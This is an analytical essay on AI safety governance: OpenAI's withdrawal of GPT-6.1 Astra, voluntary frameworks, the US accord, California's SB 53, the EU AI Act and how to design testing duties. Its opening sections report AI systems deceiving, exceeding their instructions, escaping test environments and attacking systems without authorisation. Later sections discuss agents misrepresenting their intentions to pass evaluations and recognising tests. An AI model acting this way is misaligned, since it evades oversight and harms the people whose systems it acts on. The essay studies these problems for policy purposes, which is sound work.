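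On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had scored poorly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, a capability that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

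The decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and correct the faults, and after a short delay it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra to an alignment bar that its published framework didn't clearly require. For a model with Critical cyber capability, the framework requires the company to guard against unauthorised actions as well as misuse, but it sets no pass mark for alignment. Discretion therefore produced a stricter result than a fixed rule with the wrong test might have. It also makes the decision impossible to check, because OpenAI hasn't published the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, and outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra cleared it or OpenAI changed it.

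A company's caution also does little good if its tests miss the problem. On 1 September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, run without production safeguards, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time. But on the day OpenAI withdrew the next version, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, as Jackson recounts. The tests were different, so both results may be right, but a company that relied only on the first would have had an incomplete picture of the model it was selling.

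OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the stricter requirements that followed these incidents. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI trains research models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their test environments. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The company acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases, but says the evidence gives it more confidence in them.

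An inspector with access could check the 35 seconds, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as passing a safety review. The company may eventually turn more of its practice into rules. On the day it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company is working on a framework to codify this, although it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". If OpenAI adopts the requirement, it will be moving in the opposite direction to Anthropic, from a judgement made under pressure towards a duty set in advance.

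Discretion was only one cause of OpenAI's caution. The company had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and governments were watching. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments. There were also signs of less caution. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

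Jackson gives OpenAI credit for withdrawing the model but argues that private companies shouldn't make such decisions. A company has strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market, and even if OpenAI continues to behave well, a competitor that is behind may not. The objection holds whatever OpenAI's motives, because one good decision doesn't assure the public that the company's next decision, or another company's, will also be good.

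### How much can such a short record show?

Anthropic's revision shows that even a company that presents itself as unusually careful can abandon a central safety promise because keeping it might become too expensive. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold back a finished product when no published rule plainly requires it to. But three companies over a little more than three years are far too small a sample to estimate how often either will happen.

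There is also no comparison group, because no frontier developer has worked under a framework it couldn't revise. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise if a model had triggered it, or whether a binding rule would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra sooner. Companies that expect to be careful may also write stricter frameworks, so even if many companies with strict frameworks had good records, that wouldn't prove the frameworks were responsible.

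The written rules also don't reliably predict how companies behave. OpenAI became more cautious during 2026 while the text of its main framework stayed the same. Anthropic weakened its text, but there is no known case since then of the company continuing when its old promise would have required a pause. Comparing only the documents would have revealed little about which company was about to stop training.

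The public also hears a selective account. A company has good reason to announce that it withheld a model for safety, and much less reason to announce that it released one despite serious doubts. If a company faced ten doubtful releases and held back two, outsiders might hear only about those two and conclude that it was very careful. A company could provide better evidence by stating publicly, before it tests a model, which results would lead it to withhold the model.

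## What makes a voluntary framework binding in practice?

A company can drop a voluntary promise with few consequences unless somebody outside can penalise it for doing so. Few early AI programmes gave anyone that power. In 2021 Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, of Arizona State University, published a database of 634 AI governance programmes that governments couldn't directly enforce, such as principles, standards and certification schemes. Only about 30% publicly described any mechanism for enforcing or carrying out their terms. The database ends in 2019, before any company had a frontier safety framework, so the figure doesn't cover those frameworks.

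A voluntary text can still gain force later, when a legislator, a customer, an insurer or a court starts to rely on it.

### How does a voluntary text gain force?

Legislators can refer to a voluntary framework in a law, as the EU did when it harmonised EN 18286, the quality management standard. A provider of high-risk AI can ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that it meets the same legal requirements.

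A law can also offer a defence to those who follow a framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of uses, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. The Act protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. But NIST lets organisations choose among the profile's suggested actions, so a Texas court would have to decide how many a company can skip and still substantially comply.

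Governments can make a voluntary text binding by writing it into their contracts. US defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow NIST's SP 800-171 security requirements because their contracts cite them. In March 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that included failing to implement all of those requirements. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110, and a consultant later put the true figure at −142. The scoring system made the gap easy to demonstrate. The AI RMF has none, so a contract that only cited it would be much harder to enforce.

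An insurer can make a recommended practice a condition of cover. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber insurance policy because the customer, an Illinois electronics company, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation. The company behind AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, is trying to link insurance and certification in a similar way. This could work well for errors such as a shop's mistaken refunds, but less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that.

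Courts can use a voluntary practice to decide what reasonable care requires. In the classic American case, two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. No law required radios and most tug owners didn't supply them, but in 1932 an appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". By the same reasoning, a developer that followed the AI RMF would have useful evidence of care but could still lose. It also couldn't rely on its rivals' safeguards being just as weak.

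Finally, regulators can enforce public promises that companies make voluntarily. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, including those a company was never required to make. In April 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised a tool as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text, when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general content. Workado accepted an order to stop making claims it couldn't support. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards can rarely be shown to be false the way a figure like 98% can, so companies that want to avoid liability have a reason to promise less, or more vaguely.

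Lawsuits are already adding to the pressure on frontier developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its IPO prospectus. But courts usually act after the damage is done, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Buyers and insurers can ask for evidence before they sign a contract.

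### What did the US order of June 2026 ask for?

In 2026, the US government tried to influence frontier developers without passing a law. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks in consultation with NIST and others.

One task was to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

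The order rules out using this section to require a licence or approval for new models, and it gives nobody a right to sue the government. An earlier draft had a much longer review window, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

The order's scope is a bigger limitation than its voluntary nature. It concerns cyber capability, so a badly misaligned model could fall outside the order if its hacking skills were ordinary. The 30-day period also comes before release to partners, but several of the year's worst incidents happened during companies' own tests. A developer could cooperate fully and still run a dangerous model internally for months before any official saw it.

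A month is long enough to run tests that are already prepared, but to use it well, officials also need to know what would follow from each result. The order doesn't oblige a developer to delay or change a release if the government finds a problem. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, points out that the order also sets no deadlines for the government's response and provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore learn that its model is covered but not why, which would leave it little basis for challenging the decision.

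### Can outsiders improve a framework they can't read?

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House hasn't published it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

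Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers who saw them could train models to pass, and a list of the hacking abilities that worry the National Security Agency would help attackers. But the government could still publish who conducts the tests, how long they take, what a designation leads to and how a developer can appeal.

Without such a document, outsiders who learn of the government's decisions can compare them with a model's later behaviour, but they can't tell whether a bad decision came from a poor test, a badly chosen threshold or pressure from a company. They also can't see whether anyone has changed the rules.

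Nobody outside the government and a few companies can scrutinize the text of the August framework or help check its measurements, as outsiders have done elsewhere. NIST took the AI RMF's sentence on alignment from a public comment by the Future of Life Institute. When NIST later dropped the sentence, researchers at GovAI could object because they could read both versions. Outsiders have also helped with measurement. For example, an independent analyst reran METR's time horizon estimates.

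The companies that saw the draft know more than most about testing frontier models and could presumably point out mistakes, but they had little reason to object to rules that were too lenient. A panel of independent researchers with security clearances could check the classified parts without making them public. The panel could also report how often the tests missed a known capability, but the public would have to trust its findings.

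### What did six companies agree to in September?

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

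1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
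4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord improves on the AI RMF by including a specific request that companies monitor alignment, which NIST left out of version 1.0. It also creates several chances to catch a mistake, if the auditor and the board don't rely solely on the internal team's account.

But none of the four points defines a measure of alignment, a result that should stop training, or the conditions that make an auditor independent. An auditor could confirm that a company runs its monitoring as designed without assessing whether the design is any good.

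The accord's wording is also weak. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate agreements with foreign investors for the US Treasury, judges the accord by the rules for those agreements. By law, they must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the accord, the companies say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin says a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly to develop best practices.

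Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that no enforcement mechanism accompanied it. Trump's list of agencies that could deal with misuse of frontier models included the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, which polices deceptive promises. The FTC could struggle to use the accord anyway, since a company that says it believes something should happen hasn't clearly promised to do it.

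Reactions to the framework ranged from qualified approval to demands for legislation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but says other questions about frontier AI remain unanswered. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, stresses in its newsletter that the commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

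At least one earlier temporary promise has lasted longer than planned. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that companies intended their pledges to last until regulation covered the same issues. Those pledges included internal and external attempts to make models misbehave. Three years later Congress is still at an impasse, and Martin finds the new document less detailed than the old one. The new document's signatories do accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

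### Has the accord become firmer since?

The administration has added some pressure. In October it set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force then told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). How much this binds companies depends on what officials would do to one that failed to report an incident.

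In December the six companies agreed to dates for their commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal requirements for those controls and aims to convene the independent board committee.

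The dates make the accord more useful, because a reporter can now ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. 凤凰网科技 notes that the "key areas" the controls must monitor are not fully defined. The auditors may also be in place a month before the requirements they are supposed to check, and the companies will write those requirements themselves.

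### How do California and the EU make frameworks binding?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and makes a company's own frontier safety framework legally binding. The strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and take account of recognised standards. The framework must also cover risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

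The Act doesn't set the thresholds or safeguards, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the Act took effect, Anthropic could therefore replace its promise to pause without breaking the law. In any case, Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties. Keeping the documents separate may make the voluntary policies more ambitious, since companies can include goals they aren't certain to meet. It also means that California may be unable to enforce the promises readers know best.

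SB 53 still adds duties that a company can't remove by amending its framework. Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the Act protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the Act, but other plaintiffs can cite it in their own lawsuits. According to Duball, the class action against OpenAI does so to argue that the company can't escape liability on the grounds that its agents acted autonomously.

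The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how to meet these requirements. Companies that follow its safety chapter must write a framework, apply it to each model and always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

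Signing the European code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, and must itself justify how it does so. The White House accord, which Meta did sign, adds no legal duty.

| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, for the most powerful models |
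|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | Four layers of control, with dates for some steps | A duty to publish and follow a framework, and to report incidents | Duties to evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents |
| Who supplies the detail | The companies | Each company | A code of practice, and later standards |
| Can a company opt out? | Yes | No, but it can amend its framework | No, but it can choose another way to comply |
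| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Are the penalties large enough?

Martin argues that companies will slow down only when safety failures cost them more than racing ahead earns them. In a simple version of this, a company gains G by ignoring a duty, faces a penalty F, and has a chance p of having to pay it. Following the rule is then cheaper when:

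p × F > G

Suppose a proper evaluation would delay a release by a month, at a cost of $50 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't outweigh that cost even if the company were certain to pay it. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, so a chance above about 8% of paying it would outweigh the cost of the delay. California's maximum is also fixed, so it will matter less as AI revenues rise, whereas the European maximum grows with the company's turnover.

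The calculation understates what a company could lose by breaking its framework under California's law. A prosecutor may find several violations, proof that the company broke its own published framework could help other people sue it for damages, and bad publicity can cost more than a fine. But the calculation does show why a law that gets companies to publish frameworks may not get them to follow those frameworks when doing so is expensive. For the accord, F is zero unless customers, investors or officials decide to punish a company for breaking it.

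### Does binding force remove flexibility?

Opponents of legislation argue that it would lock in today's methods just as models are changing fastest. According to Duball, US House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technology had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Europe's experience with high-risk AI supports the worry about timing. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the supporting standards by April 2025, but the first appeared in July 2026. White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that some European organisations said they couldn't comply effectively without the promised standards.

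The EU had planned to apply most of its duties for high-risk AI from August 2026, but has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A law that relies on others to supply its methods can be delayed by more than a year if those methods are late.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models avoided this problem. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026, even though no standards for them exist yet. The code of practice took less than a year to write, and companies that reject it can propose another method. So the rules for high-risk AI ran into difficulty less because they were binding than because thousands of companies had to wait for one set of documents. The few frontier developers with large safety teams can justify their own methods much more easily than a small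 firm can.

A law can meet this objection by setting the duty and leaving the method open. Texas does this by referring to the latest version of NIST's profile, so the defence in its law will change whenever NIST revises the text, with no new vote in Texas. That is convenient, but it gives some of the state's power to an agency that takes direction from the White House. SB 53 leaves the method to each company, which keeps the law current but lets companies choose how much to demand of themselves.

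An open method also needs someone who can judge it. At the summit White covered, Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), said that standards "tell you what good looks like" but not how to measure it. Making the duty compulsory would not give legislators a way to measure alignment. But a regulator can demand the evidence and penalise a company that hides it. No signatory of the accord has agreed to give anyone those powers.

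## How can a framework be written to last?

Making a duty compulsory doesn't keep its content up to date. Somebody still has to replace tests that models have outgrown, notice when new kinds of system need new rules, and stop companies from using revisions to weaken their own obligations. Drafters can move the parts that age quickly into supplements, tie reviews to events instead of dates, make duties harder to loosen than to tighten, and divide the work between institutions. They can also combine all four.

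### One testing duty in three versions

Consider a hypothetical framework for developers of AI agents, including the company that supplies the shop's helpdesk agent. Its authors want agents to stay within the permissions their users have given them. In March 2025, when the longest time horizon was about an hour, they could have written the duty in any of these ways:

- **Benchmark clause.** The developer must run the agent on the 200 tasks of AccessTest 2025, and may release it only if it stays within its permissions on at least 99% of them.
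- **State-of-the-art clause.** The developer must use state-of-the-art testing to check that the agent stays within its permissions.
- **Evidence clause.** The developer may release the agent only after an independent reviewer has accepted its evidence that the agent stays within its permissions, on tasks as long as those its users will give it. An annex lists suitable tests. The annex's editors must review it each time the longest measured time horizon doubles, and after any serious incident.

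The table applies each clause to three models. AccessTest and the outcomes are invented.

| Model's time horizon | Benchmark clause | State-of-the-art clause | Evidence clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The tasks are about as long as the work the model can do, so the result is informative | The developer runs AccessTest, as most experts would | The developer runs AccessTest, the only test in the annex |
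| 4 hours | The model passes, but nobody has checked its conduct on longer work | The developer and an auditor disagree about whether longer tasks are necessary | The annex gained longer tasks after the review at 2 hours, and this model sets off another review |
| 27 hours | The model passes, perhaps because it recognises a test that has been public for 20 months | The developer replies, truthfully, that nobody has a good test for such a model | The annex dates from the review at 16 hours, so the developer must find other evidence or limit the agent to shorter tasks |

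Under the benchmark clause, the paperwork looks equally good for all three models, although the result means less with each successive model. The state-of-the-art clause allows for better tests but doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding when the old ones have stopped working. Only the evidence clause makes the lack of a suitable test count against releasing the agent.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement on the test results, earlier trends and some information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread nuanced instructions and choose poor measures of success in open-ended research. METR was judging capability,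 but a reviewer could assess an agent's conduct in a similar way.

However, a lenient reviewer could accept weak evidence under the evidence clause. Requiring reviewers to publish their reasons would at least let others see what evidence the developer had relied on.

### A stable core with replaceable supplements

The evidence clause puts a lasting duty in the core of the framework and the tests in an annex. NIST uses the same design when it supplements the AI RMF with profiles, and outsiders can use it too. In *Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues advised NIST to keep the framework flexible and update its components as research on safety, security and capabilities progressed. Several of these UC Berkeley researchers later helped write a supplement.

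That supplement is a risk management profile for general-purpose AI and foundation models. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes version 1.1 as the first annual update. In February 2026, one of the Berkeley centres added a separate 67-page profile for AI agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), this profile classifies agents on a six-level scale, from L0, under direct human control, to L5, where people only observe. For the top two levels, it calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive logs and a system for managing permissions. The shop's agent would probably belong near the top of the scale if it issued refunds while staff only watched.

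The agent profile also covers some of the alignment problems that NIST left out of version 1.0. It warns that an agent may misrepresent its intentions to pass an evaluation, and that models can recognise tests. It recommends treating an agent as untrusted and confining it when people can't see enough of its reasoning. Adding this guidance didn't require NIST to revise the core first.

But supplements also go out of date, and they can be slow to produce. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that NIST's preliminary Cyber AI Profile followed a year of work with more than 6,500 contributors. One criticism was that the draft had no guidance on complex systems in which one AI directs the work of another. At the current rate of AI progress measured by METR, even an annual update may arrive late.

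A supplement also has little force if the core doesn't require anyone to use it, as with the AI RMF. The evidence clause avoids this problem by referring to the annex in the duty itself.

### Building tests instead of naming them

The annex's editors need a supply of new tests, and NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, published in August 2026, offers a method for building them. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". The method has four stages, which the shop could use to find out whether its agent closes complaints without solving them:

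1. **Articulate and organize.** The shop writes down what it wants to learn and why.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and builds the assessment. In NIST's terms, a set of Events and Tools produces data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts being measured. An Event might be a week of simulated complaints, a Tool might be a program that compares closed complaints with customers' later messages, and a Block might be honest record-keeping.
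3. **Apply and measure.** The shop runs the assessment.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for its decision, including what the assessment left out.

The stages would still apply if the shop switched to a far more capable agent, although it would need different Events and Tools. NIST also warns about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being reliable once people make it a target. It therefore recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real settings.

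In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the consultant Marks (2026) welcomes this flexibility but expects auditors, executives and regulators to press for a standard process, which could turn the framework into one more form to complete. Marks suggests that managers ask what an evaluation proved and what it didn't test.

The method's main weakness is that each organisation chooses its own objectives. A shop that never asks about falsely closed complaints won't build a test for them, and two shops that ask different questions can't compare their results. The evidence clause would reduce this problem by requiring every organisation to ask whether its agent stays within its permissions, leaving each to build only the test.

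NIST is also developing tests it can keep adding to. In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside organisations contribute data and tasks and developers volunteer their models. NIST keeps the data secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests, at a pace that depends on its capacity. Secret data would have kept AccessTest useful for longer, but a model might still recognise that it was being tested.

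In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST writes that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". The annex's editors would therefore have to revise both the tests and the instructions for running them.

### Reviews triggered by capability or incidents

The longest time horizon rose from about 1 hour to 27 hours over 20 months. In that period, the evidence clause would have triggered reviews at 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, while an 18-month cycle would have triggered one review and a five-year cycle none. If progress had stalled at 2 hours, the evidence clause would have triggered only one review.

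Existing AI standards mostly set reviews by date. Company policies come closest to tying updates to capability instead. Anthropic, for example, promises to update its risk report when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the company decides what counts as significant. Using a doubling in capability, measured by an outside organisation, as the trigger would leave less room for argument.

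The trigger is only as good as the measurement. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every reading were too low by that factor, each review would come late by:

log₂(2.3) × 3.6 months = 4.3 months

The reviews would still be the right distance apart, because the same error would affect every model.

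Changing the tests causes a different problem, because the same model can get a different score. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A 55% rise is almost two-thirds of a doubling, so comparing a new model's score on the new tasks with an old model's score on the old ones could trigger an unnecessary review or prevent a necessary one. The editors should compare both models on the same tasks.

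The measurement can also stop working. METR's earlier tasks became unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, the point at which the fourth review was due. The evidence clause therefore also needs a deadline, such as six months after the previous review, in case nobody can tell whether horizons have doubled.

Incidents can reveal dangers that a measure of software skill misses. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would have triggered a review whatever the latest horizon was. But incident triggers work only if companies report incidents, and a duty to reopen the rules gives them another reason not to. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST modelled on NASA's aviation safety reporting system. Reports of near misses would let the editors act before anyone got hurt.

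Most organisations shouldn't have to do anything when the most advanced AI systems improve. A spam filter doesn't become more dangerous because someone else has built a better coding agent. Barrett and colleagues proposed a quick, low-effort assessment of how general a system is, with deeper and more frequent risk assessment only for highly general ones. A framework could use that initial assessment to exempt the spam filter.

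Each review also has to finish before the next one is due. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, editors who need six months for each review will fall further behind every time. The company behind AIUC-1 revises it quarterly, so a small organisation can manage the current pace. If horizons began to double every 1.8 months, even quarterly reviews would be too slow, and the framework would have to rely more on limits that don't depend on tests, such as restrictions on an agent's access.

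### Should duties be harder to loosen than to tighten?

Frequent reviews give companies more chances to weaken a rule. A framework could let its editors tighten a rule immediately but loosen it only after publishing their reasons and getting an outside review. The case for this asymmetry is that loosening a rule late usually costs money, while tightening it late could allow irreversible harm.

The rule has no clear precedent among AI frameworks, though parts of it exist. California makes large developers publish their reasons for any significant change to their frameworks, but it doesn't require outside review or treat loosening a framework differently from tightening one.

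Companies and critics will often disagree about whether a revision loosens or tightens the framework, so the rule needs a test. The editors could list every case in which the old text requires a safeguard. If the new text requires a safeguard at least as strong in every one of those cases, the revision can take effect. Otherwise it counts as loosening, even if it adds duties elsewhere.

Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for automated research shows how this would work. Some models might have met the old definition but not the new one, so an outside reviewer would have examined the change. The reviewer would also have examined the company's decision to drop its promise to pause, and could have asked for evidence that the world would be less safe if Anthropic paused alone.

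Suppose the editors want to replace AccessTest in the evidence clause with a harder test. They could run both tests on the same agents. If every agent that fails AccessTest also fails the new test, they can switch at once. If some agents fail only AccessTest, they keep both tests until a reviewer has looked at the difference.

Outside review is hard to arrange when the evidence is commercially sensitive. For its October study of Anthropic, METR let the company redact non-public information, provided METR could say that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's interpretation.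 Anyone reviewing a loosened duty would probably face similar limits.

The rule's main weakness is that it discourages ambitious promises, because a company may never adopt a duty it expects to have trouble withdrawing. An old duty can also turn out to be dangerous. If a framework had required evaluators to test agents with live internet access, AISI's decision to restrict that access after its July incident would have counted as loosening the framework. Editors need the power to suspend a harmful requirement immediately, with the outside review to follow within a few weeks.

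### Which institution should do what?

The three designs so far assume that somebody can maintain both the duty and the tests. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, argue that traditional standards bodies cannot do this alone. The two Oxford researchers interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including standards writers at bodies such as ISO, staff at competing organisations such as industry consortia, and users of standards in government and business. They sought this range because standards writers have an interest in seeing more standards. They had to rely on insiders because no public data show which organisations adopt which standards.

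The study concentrated on standards for fairness in large language models. The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help, and that the established bodies had good reputations with governments and industry. They also described four problems:

- **Adoption.** Few organisations use the international AI standards, although ISO/IEC 42001 is starting to catch on. Interviewees felt overwhelmed by competing documents, and some noted that a certificate for a constantly changing model might soon lose its value.
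- **Values.** Standards committees settle disagreements on technical grounds, which doesn't work well for fairness. One interviewee said that a standard based on the American "four-fifths rule" for spotting discrimination would be illegal to use in the UK.
- **Participation.** Civil society groups, smaller companies and countries in the Global South often lack the time and money to take part. Some large technology companies place experts on several national committees, while OpenAI and some other advanced AI companies are largely absent.
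- **Speed.** ISO's procedures are too slow for cutting-edge issues, and attempts to include more people have sometimes slowed them further, because newcomers reopened questions on which the committee had almost agreed.

One of three responses Roberts and Ziosi considered was to replace the traditional standards bodies with faster ones, as happened with internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, and AI companies have no such need for safety standards. Governments and certifiers already rely on the traditional bodies, which gives companies a reason to follow their standards.

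Another option was to use the standards bodies' own fast-track procedures. Roberts and Ziosi thought these would still be too slow, and that their lighter scrutiny could make it easier for companies to capture the process.

They preferred to divide the work. Standards bodies would handle well-established, "trailing-edge" issues, mainly through standards for management and procedures. Faster partners, such as AI safety institutes and the consortium MLCommons, would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test the newest models. Under the evidence clause, a standards body would maintain the duty and a partner would edit the annex.

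The study is weaker evidence about alignment than about fairness, and Roberts and Ziosi don't claim their case represents all AI issues. People disagree about fairness partly because their values differ, while the lack of a test for alignment is mainly a scientific problem. But a committee that needs consensus will struggle with either.

NIST is planning a similar division. In its outline for a zero draft on AI testing, it proposes a high-level standard that doesn't prescribe particular methods, because both AI and the methods for testing it are changing so quickly. NIST would hand the draft to the standards bodies and doesn't expect to maintain it afterwards. ISO and IEC are also addressing some of the newer issues themselves. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* describes work on an ISO/IEC standard for benchmarking language models and red-teaming them (deliberately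 trying to make them misbehave). Such a standard could last if it explains how to run a good benchmark without naming specific benchmarks.

The weak point of the division is the connection between the institutions. MLCommons has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the AI safety institutes' relationships with standards bodies appeared weak. If the partner that edits the annex ran out of money, the tests would become outdated while the duty still looked current. If the partner accepted easier tests, it would weaken the duty without a vote by the standards body. The restrictions on loosening should therefore cover the annex too.

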